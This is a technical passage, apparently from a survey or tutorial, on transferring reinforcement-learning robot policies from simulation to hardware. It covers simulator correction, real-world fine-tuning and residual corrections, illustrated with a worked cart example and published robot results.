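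One proposal comes from *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning*. RL searches hard for high returns, so it tends to find the places where a simulator is wrong in its favour. The paper therefore asks for the simulator that minimises the worst error in return over all the policies of interest:

minimise over simulators: max over π of | V_π(real) − V_π(simulator) |

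A simulator can ignore whatever has no effect on return. For example, it can leave out a television showing static in the background, which is very hard to predict but does not affect return.

Searching over all policies directly takes a lot of computation. The paper shows that the worst error in return is at most a constant times the highest return in a substitute problem, where the reward at each step is the size of the simulator's error there. Ordinary RL can solve this problem. The algorithm estimates where the simulator is wrong, trains a policy to visit those places, collects real data with it and refits the simulator. In a small test, an agent had to pass through a gap in a wall where a strong wind blew. Random movement produced little data from the gap, and the algorithm collected its next samples there.

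In tests on five simulated machines, the method reduced prediction error by a factor of 1.55 to 2.20 in regions with sudden effects such as ground contact. On a pendulum, the error in those regions fell from 0.178 to 0.081 while the average error rose from 0.055 to 0.076, so an engineer comparing only average errors would have rejected the more useful model. The comparison somewhat favors the new method, because it could request more data, while the conventional model was trained only on the initial data, which under-represented these regions.

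A second experiment tested new policies trained only in the learned simulators. After a million steps of data collection, these policies came close to the best real return on all four tasks, while policies trained in a conventionally fitted simulator failed on three. The conventional version differed in both how it collected data and how it fitted the model, so the experiment doesn't show which difference mattered more. The "real" environment was also a benchmark simulator. On hardware running at 50 steps a second, collecting a million steps would take more than five hours under a policy that deliberately seeks out the least understood behaviour, which makes this approach unattractive for a humanoid robot.

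### Tuning the simulator by real performance

Anand and colleagues make the real return itself the target. They write θ for the simulator's parameters, which may include those of its reward, and φ for the policy's weights. One optimisation problem sits inside another:

- Inner problem: φ*(θ) = the φ with the highest return in the simulator with parameters θ
- Outer problem: θ* = the θ whose trained policy φ*(θ) has the highest return in reality

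To improve θ, the engineer needs to know how the real return changes with it. The chain rule gives

d(real return)/dθ = d(real return)/dφ × dφ*/dθ

The first factor is an ordinary policy gradient, which the engineer estimates from real runs. The second is the policy's sensitivity to the simulator: how far the trained weights would move if a simulator parameter changed slightly. Retraining for every small change would be far too slow, but there is a shortcut. When training has converged, the policy gradient in the simulator, g(φ, θ), is zero. After a small change in θ, the weights have to move just enough to make it zero again, so

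dφ*/dθ = −(∂g/∂φ)⁻¹ ∂g/∂θ

Every term on the right-hand side comes from simulated runs. The formula applies to any smooth policy trained by policy gradients, whereas earlier methods required the policy to be computed from a value function in a particular way.

In the cart example, θ is the simulated strength b and φ is the gain k. Solving Bellman's equation for any b gives

k = (√(b² + 4) − b) / 2

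so at b = 1 the sensitivity dk/db is −0.276. On the real cart, the cost changes by −1.132 per unit of gain near k = 0.618. The product is 0.313, so lowering the simulated strength by 0.1 should reduce the real cost by about 0.031. Repeated small steps lead to b = 0.5, where the gradient vanishes.

As stated, the procedure retrains the policy fully after every change to the simulator. Anand and colleagues prove that this is unnecessary if the critic and its sensitivities change fastest, the policy more slowly and the simulator parameters slowest. The policy then stays close to the best one for the current simulator. The procedure converges only to a local optimum. The proof also requires ∂g/∂φ to be invertible, but in a large network with redundant weights it may be nearly singular, which makes the steps in θ huge and erratic. Anand and colleagues recommend damping the calculation and taking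 small steps.

Their experiments are small demonstrations. The first two test the sensitivity formula on a problem with three states and two actions and on a noisy linear system much like the cart, with five random starting simulators each. In both, the real return improved until the procedure converged. In the third, a simulated quadcopter has to hold its position, and a second copy of the simulator stands in for the real world. The training simulator started with half the true mass, and its policy hovered in the wrong place. The bi-level method corrected the position, but the simulator's mass did not settle at the true value.

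That last result doesn't mean the method failed at its own goal, since many values of θ can produce an equally good policy. But the fitted mass is not a measurement, and an engineer who later used it to predict battery life, or to train for a different task, could be badly wrong. Anand and colleagues suggest using predictive accuracy to choose among simulators that train equally good policies. Their plots show that direct fine-tuning on the "real" quadcopter also reduced the gap, so the experiment gives no reason to prefer the more complicated method.

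### Predicting where the policy should move

The same sensitivity is useful when the engineer already knows how a parameter has changed. Shi, Shishika and Wang (2026), in *Adapting to Changes in Agent Behavior via Finite-Depth Policy Sensitivity*, use it to move the weights before any new training:

new weights ≈ old weights + sensitivity × change in the parameter

When the cart's strength falls from 1 to 0.5, the straight-line estimate of the gain is 0.618 + 0.276 × 0.5 = 0.756. The ideal gain is 0.781, but the estimate's cost of 2.563 is almost the best possible 2.562, so one multiplication recovers 98 per cent of what retraining could. The estimate works because the cart's ideal gain is nearly linear in b. It would work less well for a walking robot that must change its gait when a motor weakens.

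Calculating the sensitivity exactly requires tracing the effects of a small change through every later step of a run. Shi and colleagues trace them for a chosen number of steps, T, and then use the critic's value, treated as a constant. Their bound on the resulting error shrinks as T grows and reaches zero when T covers the whole run.

They tested this in a pursuit game on a grid. The learning policy controls two attackers, one of which carries a key to the far side, and a defender has to guess which one. The parameter is how much the defender relies on its guess. It describes an opponent's behaviour rather than a physical constant, but the calculation has the same form. On a 6 × 6 grid, five or seven steps gave smaller errors than an estimate from complete recorded games at every sample size tested. On a 20 × 20 grid, they made six changes to the defender and used T = 1. Before any further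 training, the adjusted policies scored 0.21 to 0.66 more on average than the unadjusted ones. Further training preserved the advantage in several cases and gradually narrowed it in others.

The theoretical bound is very loose at T = 1 and γ = 0.99, so the support for such a shallow calculation comes from the six trials. The method also requires the transition probabilities and their derivative with respect to the parameter. An engineer with a good simulator may have both, but they aren't available to someone who doesn't know what changed.

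### When to correct the simulator

This approach suits a machine that takes little compute to simulate but is dangerous or expensive to run. The simulated machine can fall thousands of times without harm, and the engineer can combine the correction with domain randomisation. Anand and colleagues add that tuning a few physical parameters can be easier and more stable than tuning a very large network. The corrected simulator can also be used to train the next policy.

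Fitting the simulator's physical parameters works best when they can express the fault. Suppose the real actuator has full strength but can't move the cart more than 0.3 in a step. From x = 1, the command of −0.618 moves the cart only 0.3, giving an estimated strength b of 0.49. From x = 0.3, the command of −0.185 moves it the full distance, giving an estimate of 1. No single value of b fits both, and a least-squares fit will return a number in between that depends on where the log was recorded. The engineer can detect this by fitting to some runs and checking the predictions on others with different starting positions and commands. If the errors remain and vary with the state, the model has the wrong form. Adding the limit to the simulator would fix this, as would a learned action correction that depends on the state and the command.

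## Continuing training on the real system

Some faults cannot be reproduced by changing the simulator's parameters or altering the actions. In those cases, the engineer can run the policy on the real machine and keep training it on the data it collects. This fine-tuning does not require a model of the fault, because every recorded transition reflects the true dynamics. However, the policy may get much worse before it improves, or may never recover.

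### How a good policy gets worse

Real transitions are scarce, so most of this work uses off-policy algorithms, which store past transitions in a replay buffer and can learn from each one many times. After some real data has arrived, the critic fits neither the simulator nor the real machine.

The cart shows what happens if the actor follows such a critic. One pass of critic training on real data replaces each estimate with the observed cost of a step plus the old estimate for the next state. After one pass the estimated cost of a push u is

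x² + u² + 1.618(x + 0.5u)²

The critic now reflects the weak actuator, but it still underestimates the cost of being far from the mark, so hard pushes look like poor value. The push with the lowest estimate is −0.576x. An actor that adopts it lowers its gain from 0.618, although the ideal gain is 0.781. If the actor waits while the critic trains on the unchanged policy, it gets better advice:

| Critic passes before the actor moves | New gain | Real cost from x = 1 |
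|---|---|---|
| None (old policy) | 0.618 | 2.645 |
| 1 | 0.576 | 2.701 |
| 2 | 0.700 | 2.580 |
| 3 | 0.752 | 2.564 |
| Many | 0.796 | 2.562 |

The impatient cart soon recovers, because one more critic pass raises its gain to about 0.700. A robot with dozens of state variables may not recover. On the real system, it reaches states that were rare in simulation, where the critic's errors are large, and the actor's updates favor the actions the critic overestimates most. The next policy therefore visits states that the data cover even less well, and its transitions shift the critic's target again. On a simulated race car with only a mild error in its dynamics, As and colleagues recorded this process, which they call a downward spiral. As performance fell, the critic's estimates rose above the observed returns across most of the new data.

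### A bound on the distortion

As and colleagues use a simple argument to show which settings matter. Let φ be the critic's parameters and θ the actor's. If the policy and the replay buffer stayed fixed, critic training would settle at some value φ_eq. The tracking error is e = φ − φ_eq. Because φ_eq moves when new data arrive at the end of an episode and whenever θ changes, the critic has to keep adjusting toward it.

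1. Close to φ_eq, one critic step multiplies the error by I − β_Q A, where β_Q is the critic's learning rate and A is the curvature of its loss. Assume that this shrinks any error to at most a fraction q of its size, with q below 1.
2. After M critic steps with the actor held still, the error is at most q^M ‖e‖.
3. The actor then takes one step with learning rate β_π, along a gradient that it gets from the critic. To a first approximation, the remaining error changes this gradient by C times the error, where C measures how strongly the gradient depends on the critic's parameters.

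The difference between the actor's new parameters and those it would have reached with a settled critic is therefore bounded:

distortion ≤ β_π ‖C‖ q^M ‖e‖

For the cart, the error in the estimated cost from x = 1 falls from 1.027 to 0.490 and then to 0.234, so each pass multiplies it by 0.4775. With a slower critic, for example q = 0.9, increasing M from 1 to 20 lowers q^M from 0.9 to 0.12.

Reducing β_π shrinks the useful part of the actor's step as much as the distortion, so the policy improves more slowly. But the smaller step also moves φ_eq less, so the critic needs less adjustment to reach it.

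The argument holds only near φ_eq and assumes that critic training is stable there, an assumption that can fail in a bad run. It bounds the error in one update but doesn't directly bound the return. An engineer can't calculate a safe M from it, because q and C are unknown for a real robot.

### What worked on three robots

In their experiments, As and colleagues used Soft Actor-Critic (SAC), a standard off-policy algorithm, and repeated each experiment with three random seeds.

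| Robot | Task | Fault before fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Franka Emika Panda arm | Find, grasp and lift a cube, using a 64 × 64 greyscale image | Reached the cube but often failed to grasp or lift it |
| Unitree Go1, a four-legged robot | Follow commands for speed and turning | Unstable on some commands |
| Remote-controlled race car | Park at a goal as fast as possible, with 60 actions a second | Overshot the goal |

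The Go1's fault was partly artificial. A policy trained on the usual range of speeds transferred well without fine-tuning, so the researchers narrowed the range in simulation to leave room for improvement. For all three robots, they also tried policies trained with PPO, which roboticists use more often for direct transfer. These policies also did much worse on the hardware than the fine-tuned SAC policies, so the initial faults were not specific to SAC.

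Updating the actor less often than the critic made the clearest difference. All three robots improved with one actor update for every 20 critic updates and a low actor learning rate, but none improved with one actor update per critic update and a shared learning rate, even when training began with a buffer of real data from the old policy. The delay and the learning rate changed together, so we can't tell from this comparison how much each contributed. In further tests between simulators, with delays of 1, 5, 10 and 20 critic updates per actor update, longer delays made training much more stable. The same was true of TD3, another off-policy algorithm, whose default delay of 2 was too short for some of the changes in dynamics.

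Keeping the simulator's replay buffer at the start of training on the real robots made learning faster and more stable, because the mix of training data then changed gradually. But the simulated transitions have the wrong dynamics, so the researchers reduced their share from half to zero over five episodes. They also ran trials in series of four on each robot. Each trial after the first could reuse real data from the earlier ones, and performance improved as this data accumulated.

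If the simulator's buffer is no longer available, the engineer can run the old policy for a while without updating anything, then start training on the transitions it collects. The Go1 and the race car lost noticeable performance without this warm start, but the arm learned well with or without it.

The arm succeeded almost every time after roughly ten minutes, including time spent resetting the robot and sending data over the internet. People still had to return the robots to their starting positions after each episode and keep them safe.

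### The procedure

The settings below are those that As and colleagues used, and they are a reasonable starting point for a similar machine.

1. Save the actor, the critic, the optimiser's state and the target network (a slowly updated copy of the critic that supplies its training targets). Save the simulator's replay buffer too, if possible.
2. Restore all of these for the real run. Without the old buffer, run the frozen policy for 1,250 to 5,000 transitions first.
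3. Run one episode with the current policy and store it.
4. Between episodes, make 1,250 critic updates. Draw half of each batch from the old buffer at first, and phase out simulated data over the first five episodes.
5. After every 20 critic updates, make one actor update with a learning rate of 0.00001.
6. Reset the machine and return to step 3.

Because training happens between episodes, a slow calculation can't delay the controller. The critic gets 1,250 updates each time, which is about five per new transition on the arm and the car (250-step episodes) and about one on the Go1 (1,000-step episodes).

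### Fine-tuning without the old data

The warm start comes from Zhou, Peng and colleagues (2024), who studied policies pre-trained on a fixed set of recorded transitions instead of in a simulator (*Efficient Online Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning Need Not Retain Offline Data*). They use "unlearning" for an initial drop in performance that the policy may recover from, and "forgetting" for the loss of so much of the earlier training that recovery is nearly impossible.

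The performance of CQL, CalQL and IQL, three common algorithms for learning from recorded data, dropped sharply when they continued training on a simulated kitchen task without the old data. CQL and IQL never recovered, and CalQL struggled to get past its original level. Their critics' estimates were too low, whereas those in the race car were too high. CQL and CalQL give low values to actions that are missing from the data, to stop the policy from trying them. Once the policy runs, it encounters such actions, and their low values spread to the states that lead to them. IQL instead keeps the policy close to the recorded behaviour, but its estimates fell too. The policy loses its skill before the critic recovers.

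Zhou and colleagues collect 5,000 transitions with the frozen policy, discard the old data and switch to SAC, which uses neither pessimistic values nor a constraint of this kind. They use ten critic networks to average out some of the critic's errors, and make four updates per transition. Performance still dipped at first but recovered quickly. On their simulated tasks, this method learned faster than, or about as fast as, methods that kept the old data.

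On a real Franka arm, the pre-trained policy inserted pegs into holes in 13 of 20 attempts. After 18 minutes, 11 of them spent on the warm start, it succeeded in all 20. A strong competing method, which started with an untrained policy and the same recorded data in its buffer, succeeded in none after 50 minutes.

Here the recorded data came from the same robot and task, so there was no dynamics gap. The paper found that 5,000 fresh transitions worked better than 5,000 old ones, whereas As and colleagues got good results by keeping old data. The findings are compatible because both groups want the critic to adjust gradually at the start and learn from the current policy's data later. Using the simulator's buffer briefly is worthwhile if it is still available, but losing it is little cause for concern.

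### Changing fewer numbers

*SLowRL* tries to make fine-tuning safer by restricting what it can change. It uses low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a technique from large language models. A layer of a neural network multiplies its input x by a matrix of weights, W₀. LoRA freezes W₀ and adds the product of two thin matrices:

output = W₀x + BAx

The rank is the number of columns in B and the number of rows in A. At rank one, B is a single column and A is a single row, so a layer with 256 inputs and 256 outputs has 512 trainable numbers instead of 65,536. B starts at zero, so training begins with exactly the old policy.

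The system also has a safety filter. If the robot tilts too far, a separate recovery policy takes over and returns it to a stable standing position. The researchers chose the limits of the safe region by hand, because limits learned in simulation did not match the real robot.

They tested a Unitree Go2, another four-legged robot, using PPO. Its starting policy was fragile by design. These are the average numbers of falls and other failures in a training run, over four seeds:

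| Method | Trot | Jump |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tune all weights, no safety filter | 14.25 | 69.0 |
| Fine-tune all weights, with the filter | 7.5 | 17.5 |
| Rank-one changes, with the filter | 0 | 2.0 |

(The paper's text gives 27 instead of 17.5 for jumping with the filter, and reports no failures for the rank-one method.) Both versions with the filter had the same protection, so the smaller numbers in the last row suggest that the rank limit itself helped.

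*SLowRL* reports that its method takes 46.5 per cent less time than fine-tuning all weights. This figure averages reductions of 38 per cent for trotting and 55 per cent for jumping, both measured in transfer from one simulator to another. The hardware comparison covers only the jump. In 60 minutes, the rank-one method raised the average reward from −19 to −7, while fine-tuning all weights levelled off near −15.

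Higher ranks did no better than rank one. Among ranks 1, 2, 4 and 8, rank one reached the old simulated performance first, after 75 minutes, and the others had not overtaken it after 230 minutes. All four used the same learning rate, so better tuning might have helped the higher ranks. The researchers expect that stairs or debris might need a higher rank.

### What a low-rank limit does not limit

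These results don't guarantee that a rank-one change will have only a small effect on the robot's behaviour. At rank one, B is a single column b and A is a single row a, so the layer's output changes by b(a·x). This change always lies along b, in proportion to a·x. The rank limit restricts its direction but not its size, because training can make a and b arbitrarily long.

In the cart's policy, u = −0.618x, the weight matrix is a single number, so any change to it has rank one. One such change, raising the gain to 5, would move the real cart from x to −1.5x at each step, taking it further and further from its mark. Changes would still have rank one if the cart had more sensors, because with one actuator and, say, ten feedback gains, the weights form a single row.

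The limit therefore bounds the number of trainable parameters and the number of independent directions in which each layer can change, but not the size of the change. To restrict the size, the engineer could cap the size of BA, which caps the change in a layer's output for inputs of a given size, or penalise differences between the old and new policies' action probabilities. With a residual policy, the engineer can put a fixed cap on the correction itself. Even that only limits single actions, and small changes in action can accumulate into a very different path.

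*SLowRL* tested for gentler behaviour by measuring how much the action changed from one step to the next. Over training, this fell by 88.9 per cent for trotting with rank-one changes and by 38.9 per cent when all weights were trained. For jumping, it fell by 35.7 and 5.7 per cent respectively. The rank-one runs were smoother even though their learning rate was ten times as high. These results are encouraging for the two gaits, but they don't show what the adjusted policy would do in a state that neither gait visits.

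### Taking guidance from the simulator's value function

Simulation-guided fine-tuning, the method of Yin and colleagues, keeps the simulator's value function as a guide throughout real training. It changes the reward for a step from s to s' to

r(s) + γV_sim(s') − V_sim(s)

and optimises only the next H steps. When these rewards are added up with discounting, the intermediate values cancel. The policy is left to maximise the real rewards for H steps plus γ^H V_sim of the state it reaches. The simulator thus supplies the long-term goal, and the real data only have to teach the policy how to get a short way towards it.

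Adding value differences to the reward is an old technique that leaves the best policy unchanged over an infinite horizon, but cutting the horizon to H steps changes it. With H = 1, training on the weak cart solves the same problem as in the first critic pass and produces a gain of 0.576, which is worse than the starting policy. With H = 3, the gain is 0.750 and the cost is 2.564, almost the best possible. A longer horizon relies less on the simulator but requires more real data.

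According to the theory behind the method, a short horizon is enough if V_sim is "improvable", meaning that from every state some real action leads to a reward plus discounted next value at least as high as V_sim. This implies that the best real policy earns at least V_sim from every state, so the condition fails whenever V_sim overestimates what the real system can earn, as it does for the weak cart. The condition is more plausible when the real machine can reproduce the simulated motion with different commands without losing reward.

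The method did well on five tasks with a real Franka arm: hammering a nail, inserting a table leg, and pushing a puck, a towel and a soft ball. Policies taken directly from simulation did poorly on all five, even when the simulator had been fitted to real data. Fine-tuning reached 100 per cent success at hammering and pushing within an hour, and 70 per cent at insertion within two hours. Fine-tuning with the same reward but without the short horizon did worse, so the shaping alone does not account for the result. Some of the successes used H = 1, which suggests that a very short horizon is less of a problem in tasks with a clear direction of progress than in the cart task, which balances distance against effort. Calculating the rewards required measured object positions, and the researchers found tuning for the real robot time-consuming.

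In *Simulation Distillation* (Levy, Westenbroek and colleagues, 2026), which shares several researchers with the earlier project, standard RL fine-tuning often collapsed on real insertion and assembly tasks. Simulation-guided fine-tuning avoided the collapse but learned more slowly than the paper's own method, which retrains only a model of the dynamics and plans with it. Neither project compared its method with the delayed actor updates of As and colleagues, so the baselines may have collapsed partly because of their settings.

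These results seem to conflict with *SLowRL*, where a frozen value function prevented convergence. Levy and colleagues found that training the value function on the small amount of real data caused forgetting. The results probably differ because the value functions were used for different purposes. A frozen value function can rank how close a peg is to its hole after a few real or correctly predicted steps. In *SLowRL*, it was used to evaluate whether small changes to a jump were improvements, but its estimates were based on the old dynamics. Levy and colleagues also acknowledge that freezing can limit performance once the value function no longer separates good real runs from better ones.

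### Using simulated data without inheriting its bias

In the method of As and colleagues, the critic's targets are partly wrong as long as the replay buffer mixes simulated and real transitions. *Simulation-aided Reinforcement Learning with Control Variates* (Hemo, Sefi and colleagues, 2026) proposes using simulated data only to reduce the random error in estimates from real data.

A control variate is a quantity Y that varies together with the quantity X being measured and has a known average, E[Y]. Instead of averaging X, one averages

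X − λ(Y − E[Y])

The term in brackets has an average of zero, so the result is unbiased for any Y. The best choice of λ reduces the variance to 1 − ρ² times its original value, where ρ is the correlation between X and Y. A correlation of 0.8 removes 64 per cent of the variance.

Suppose the engineer wants the cart's average real cost over random starting positions but can make only a few real runs. The real cost is X = 2.645x² and the simulated cost from the same start is Y = 1.618x². If the few starts lie unusually far from the mark, the averages of both costs over those starts are too high. Thousands of simulated runs give the true average of Y, so the engineer can calculate how much the few starts raised it. Subtracting λ = 1.635 times that excess from the average of X removes the error completely, although the simulator's costs are nearly 40 per cent too low.

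Hemo and colleagues apply this to the critic's training loss. For each real state and action, they reset the simulator to that state, apply the same action and calculate the loss using the simulated next state. They subtract λ times this simulated loss from the real loss, then add back λ times its average over a large set of simulated data, reweighted to match the states and actions in the real data. This can correct for an unrepresentative sample of states and actions, but it can't remove the noise that arises when the same real action leads to different next states. In practice, a trained classifier estimates the weights, and errors in them can bias the result.

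On a simulated humanoid with altered gravity, the control variate method estimated values more accurately than real data alone at every amount of data tested. Plain mixing was best with very little real data, but the control variate became more accurate after about 2,000 samples. When the researchers fine-tuned policies on two other simulated robots, the methods performed similarly for small and medium dynamics gaps. For large gaps, the control variate was clearly best on one robot and tied for best on the other.

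The "real" machines in these tests were all simulators. Resetting a simulator to a state that the real machine visited also requires knowing the complete state, which is seldom possible when a robot handles objects observed only through a camera. The method is worth trying on a well-instrumented machine with a poor simulator if phasing out the simulated data leaves too little to learn from.

### Recognising failure and deciding when to stop

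The return alone is a slow and ambiguous warning. Even the successful runs of Zhou and colleagues began with a dip, and by the time a lasting decline is obvious the policy may have lost its skill. The engineer should therefore watch several other quantities:

- **The critic's estimate minus the observed discounted return, on new episodes.** Widespread positive errors accompanied the race car's spiral, while critics pre-trained to be pessimistic fell too low.
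- **The critic's training error on a fixed sample of old transitions.** In the failed runs of Zhou and colleagues this error grew while the error on new data stayed small, so the ordinary training loss gave no warning. Some growth is natural if the old transitions are simulated, because their dynamics are wrong.
- **The difference between the new and old policies' action probabilities,** on states that matter for the task.
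- **Sudden changes between successive actions,** and the number of times the safety filter intervenes.

None of these papers tests a stopping rule, but the bound suggests what to try first. If the critic's errors grow, the engineer can pause the actor and train only the critic on data from the unchanged policy, as in the warm start. If the errors then shrink, the engineer can resume actor updates with a longer delay. If the return stays below that of the original policy, or the robot starts moving dangerously, the engineer should restore the last good copy, including its critic and optimiser state, because training the restored actor with a damaged critic would make the policy worse again.

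Successful training should stop when further gains are too small to measure. The cart's cost can improve by at most 0.083. If that cost varied between runs with a standard deviation of 0.2, the engineer would need nearly 50 runs of each policy before an improvement of that size exceeded two standard errors.

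## Adding a learned correction to a frozen policy

When an engineer fine-tunes a policy, every update changes weights that already produce useful behaviour. Residual reinforcement learning leaves those weights alone. The engineer freezes the trained policy, which becomes the base policy, and trains a second, much smaller network to correct its actions:

executed action = base action + λ × correction

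The small network is the residual policy. If its output lies between −1 and 1, the largest change it can make to an action is λ, its authority limit.

Silver et al. and Johannink et al. introduced the method in 2018 and 2019 by adding learned corrections to hand-designed controllers. *What Makes Value Learning Efficient in Residual Reinforcement Learning?* (Ma, Li et al., 2026) describes how it later spread to large networks that imitate human demonstrations. Most of the recent evidence therefore concerns base policies trained by imitation rather than by RL in a simulator. The correction works the same way for these policies, but they come without a critic.

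### Setting up the correction

The correction should have no effect at first. In *Residual Compliant Policy*, Jiang, Cai and colleagues (2026) set the last layer of the residual network to zero, so training starts from the base policy's behaviour.

This takes more care if the two controllers have different kinds of output. *Residual MPC* (Jeon, Lee and colleagues, 2025) added a correction to an MPC planner that sends torques to a humanoid's motors, but learned walking policies usually output target joint positions. If the network does too, an output of zero still produces a torque that pulls each joint towards its default pose. A small λ keeps this early influence weak. Alternatively, the network can output torques or shift the planner's own joint targets, so that an output of zero changes nothing.

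The residual policy needs inputs that indicate when the base action will fail. Jiang and colleagues use a residual policy on a robot arm that tips boxes and cubes with a pusher. It observes the object's tilt, the pusher's position relative to the object, the base action, the contact force, the tracking error and its own previous correction. Extra inputs can make transfer less reliable. Jeon and colleagues found this with another simulator and with the robot when they let their network observe the planner's torques and predicted states. They kept only the robot's state, its gait phase and the value of the planner's plan.

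The critic should score the executed action, which is the base policy's action plus the correction, rather than the correction alone. Suppose the base policy for the cart randomly chose a push of −0.5 or −0.7 from x = 1. A correction of −0.1 would make the push −0.6 or −0.8. These have different results, but a critic that scored only the correction would have to give both the same score. In *Accelerating Residual Reinforcement Learning with Uncertainty Estimation*, Dodeja, Schmeckpeper and colleagues (2025) compared the two kinds of critic on a simulated lifting task. Both worked when the base policy was deterministic, but only the critic that scored the executed action worked when the base policy was random.

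If the base policy came from actor-critic training, its old critic can also serve as a starting point because it already scores whole actions. However, it still contains the simulator's errors.

### How much authority the cart needs

The ideal correction for the weak cart, −0.163x, is 26 per cent of the base action of −0.618x. Suppose the engineer allows it only 20 per cent. The highest possible gain is then 1.2 × 0.618 = 0.742. From x = 1, a gain of k on the real cart costs

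(1 + k²) / (k − 0.25k²)

which is 2.566 for k = 0.742. The base policy costs 2.645 and the best policy 2.562, so the capped correction recovers about 95 per cent of the avoidable loss. The cost changes very little near its minimum, so the last part of the correction is worth almost nothing.

The cap also limits how much a bad correction can raise the cost. If the residual policy weakens every push as much as it can, the gain falls to 0.494 and the cost rises to 2.872. Even a correction that changed erratically from step to step would leave the cost between 2.566 and 2.872. The correction can therefore lower the cost by at most 0.079 or raise it by at most 0.227.

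A cap proportional to the base action allows no correction where that action is zero. Suppose the floor slopes and carries the cart 0.05 away from its mark at each step. Under the base policy, the cart comes to rest 0.162 from the mark, where its push balances the slope. Even the full 20 per cent correction reduces this distance only to 0.135, because the permitted correction shrinks with the base action as the cart approaches the mark. A fixed limit of λ = 0.1 allows a correction large enough to cancel the slope's effect completely.

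Ma and colleagues use fixed limits of 0.1 or 0.2, depending on the task. With a limit of 0.1 on the level floor, the ideal correction for the weak cart, starting from x = 1, is held at the limit for two steps and stays within it after that. The cost is 2.568, nearly as low as with the proportional cap.

If the replay check has given a rough estimate of the actuator's strength, the engineer can use it to calculate how high the correction's limit is likely to need to be. Logging how often the correction reaches that limit during training also helps. If it is almost always at the limit, it needs a higher limit or a better base policy.

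### Small corrections can have large effects

Suppose a faulty residual policy with a fixed limit of 0.1 always adds +0.1 on the level floor. The cart no longer reaches its mark and settles 0.162 away, where the base policy's push cancels the correction. Without discounting, the total penalty is infinite because every further step adds to it.

The displacement depends on how strongly the base policy pulls the machine back. If it shrinks any error to a fraction ρ of its size at each step, and the correction can move the machine by at most d per step, then

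largest lasting displacement = d / (1 − ρ)

For the cart, d = 0.05 and ρ = 0.691, which gives 0.162. With ρ = 0.99, the same correction could displace the cart by 5. If nothing pulls the system back, as when a walking robot follows speed commands without knowing its position, the displacement can grow without limit.

Experiments also show that limited corrections can change behaviour greatly. In *Behavioral Mode Discovery for Fine-tuning Multimodal Generative Policies*, Longhini, Emukpere and colleagues (2026) started with policies that could do a task in several ways, such as taking different routes around obstacles. They trained the policies further with different methods and counted how many of these behaviours still succeeded at least 80 per cent of the time. One method was Policy Decorator, a residual method by Yuan and colleagues that sets a fixed limit on the size of its corrections.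 Another was DPPO, which fine-tunes the weights of diffusion policies, networks that produce an action by gradually refining random noise.

| Simulated task | Behaviours | Kept with Policy Decorator | Kept with DPPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach four goals, reward rotated by 22.5° | 4 | 4 | 2.3 |
| Reach four goals, reward rotated by 45° | 4 | 2 | 1.7 |
| Four-legged robot, four goals | 4 | 3.7 | 1.3 |
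| Lift an object | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Avoid obstacles | 24 | 1 | 6.3 |
| Kitchen, three subtasks in any order | 24 | 1 | 0.7 |

The numbers are averages over three training runs. The residual method did best on the tasks with four goals, which Longhini and colleagues attribute to its small corrections. On the obstacle task, the original policy had mastered 20 of the 24 behaviours, but the corrected policy retained only one route. It succeeded 98 per cent of the time. Longhini and colleagues suspect that the reward favoured shorter routes. Adding a reward for keeping the behaviours distinguishable raised the number retained to 7.3. An engineer who needs several routes should therefore test each one, even though the base network is unchanged.

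### Training the critic

Ma and colleagues studied why residual methods learn slowly. Policy Decorator, one of the best, needs more than a million interactions. In experiments with SAC on simulated tasks where robot arms and hands handle objects, Ma and colleagues traced the slow learning to two problems with the critic.

The first problem is a cold start. The base policy is already competent, but a new critic has not been trained on the states it visits, so the critic's early estimates can ruin the combined policy. The remedy is to start with data collected by the base policy, much as Zhou and colleagues did. Without this warm-start data, the correction failed completely on a peg-insertion task requiring sub-millimetre precision, and the critic's estimates moved away from the base policy's true returns. More data helped, and Ma and colleagues settled on 20,000 transitions. Adding random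 noise to widen exploration did not help, and the peg task failed again when noise was added at each step.

Ma and colleagues also tried training the critic on its own before the correction started to learn. Waiting for the critic had helped the cart, but here it was useless or harmful. The difference comes from a term in SAC that rewards random actions:

critic's target = r + γ [ Q(s', a') − α log π(a' | s') ]

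A new residual policy outputs almost exactly zero every time, so its usual action has a very high probability density and log π is large and positive. Even with a small α, the last term becomes a penalty far larger than the task reward. The critic learns this penalty, and its estimates fall sharply. When Ma and colleagues removed the term during the first phase, the estimates stayed accurate, but learning was no faster because the target changed when normal training began. With SAC, it is therefore better to collect data with the frozen policy and then start training the critic and the correction together.

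The second problem is that the corrections can be too small for the critic to judge their effect reliably. With λ = 0.1, the strongest correction changes the cart's first push from −0.618 to −0.718. If the base policy chooses all the later pushes, this lowers the cost by only 0.043 out of 2.645. A critic with a 2 per cent error could miss the improvement or get its sign wrong. Ma and colleagues address this with layer normalisation, which rescales the values inside each layer of the critic to a standard mean and spread. On the peg task, this roughly doubled how strongly the critic's estimate responded to the correction. Normalising the actor as well did not help.

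With both remedies, the peg policy reached 90 per cent success about six times as fast as Policy Decorator. The method was also the fastest across the other tasks. Ma and colleagues repeated each of those tasks with eight random seeds. Removing either remedy slowed learning. All the tests were in simulation, and none transferred a policy to different dynamics, although two tasks used faucets or chairs that the base policy had not seen.

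### Deciding when to correct

Some methods limit both the size of the correction and how often it is applied. Policy Decorator starts with the base action alone and gradually raises the probability of adding the correction. Ma and colleagues omit this schedule because it makes the data come from a changing mixture of two policies, and because the protection it gives is unnecessary once the critic learns well.

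Dodeja and colleagues instead apply the correction only where the base policy is uncertain. They measure uncertainty by the distance from the current state to the nearest state in the training data, or by how much several base policies disagree. The uncertainty threshold for applying the correction falls to zero during training, so the correction eventually applies everywhere. When they kept the threshold constant, the combined policy could not outperform the base policy.

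The method assumes that a confident base policy is right. This assumption failed on two kitchen tasks whose training data included aimless demonstrations. Many states were familiar, but the demonstrated actions there were often unhelpful. With the distance measure, the corrected policy did no better than the base policy, while the disagreement measure still worked.

A dynamics gap can break the same assumption. The weak cart visits positions between 0 and 1, all familiar from simulation, so every copy of the old policy would choose the same wrong push. Their low uncertainty would keep the correction away from the fault until the threshold had fallen. This approach works better for unfamiliar objects or positions than for a weak motor.

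### Corrections on arms and humanoids

Jiang and colleagues limit both what the correction can change and by how much. The arm's low-level controller makes it behave like a spring attached to a moving reference point. The correction shifts only this point, while the base policy still chooses the arm's orientation and stiffness. When the arm presses against an object that does not move, shifting the point by δ changes the steady contact force by the stiffness times δ, so an engineer can limit the change in force by limiting the shift.

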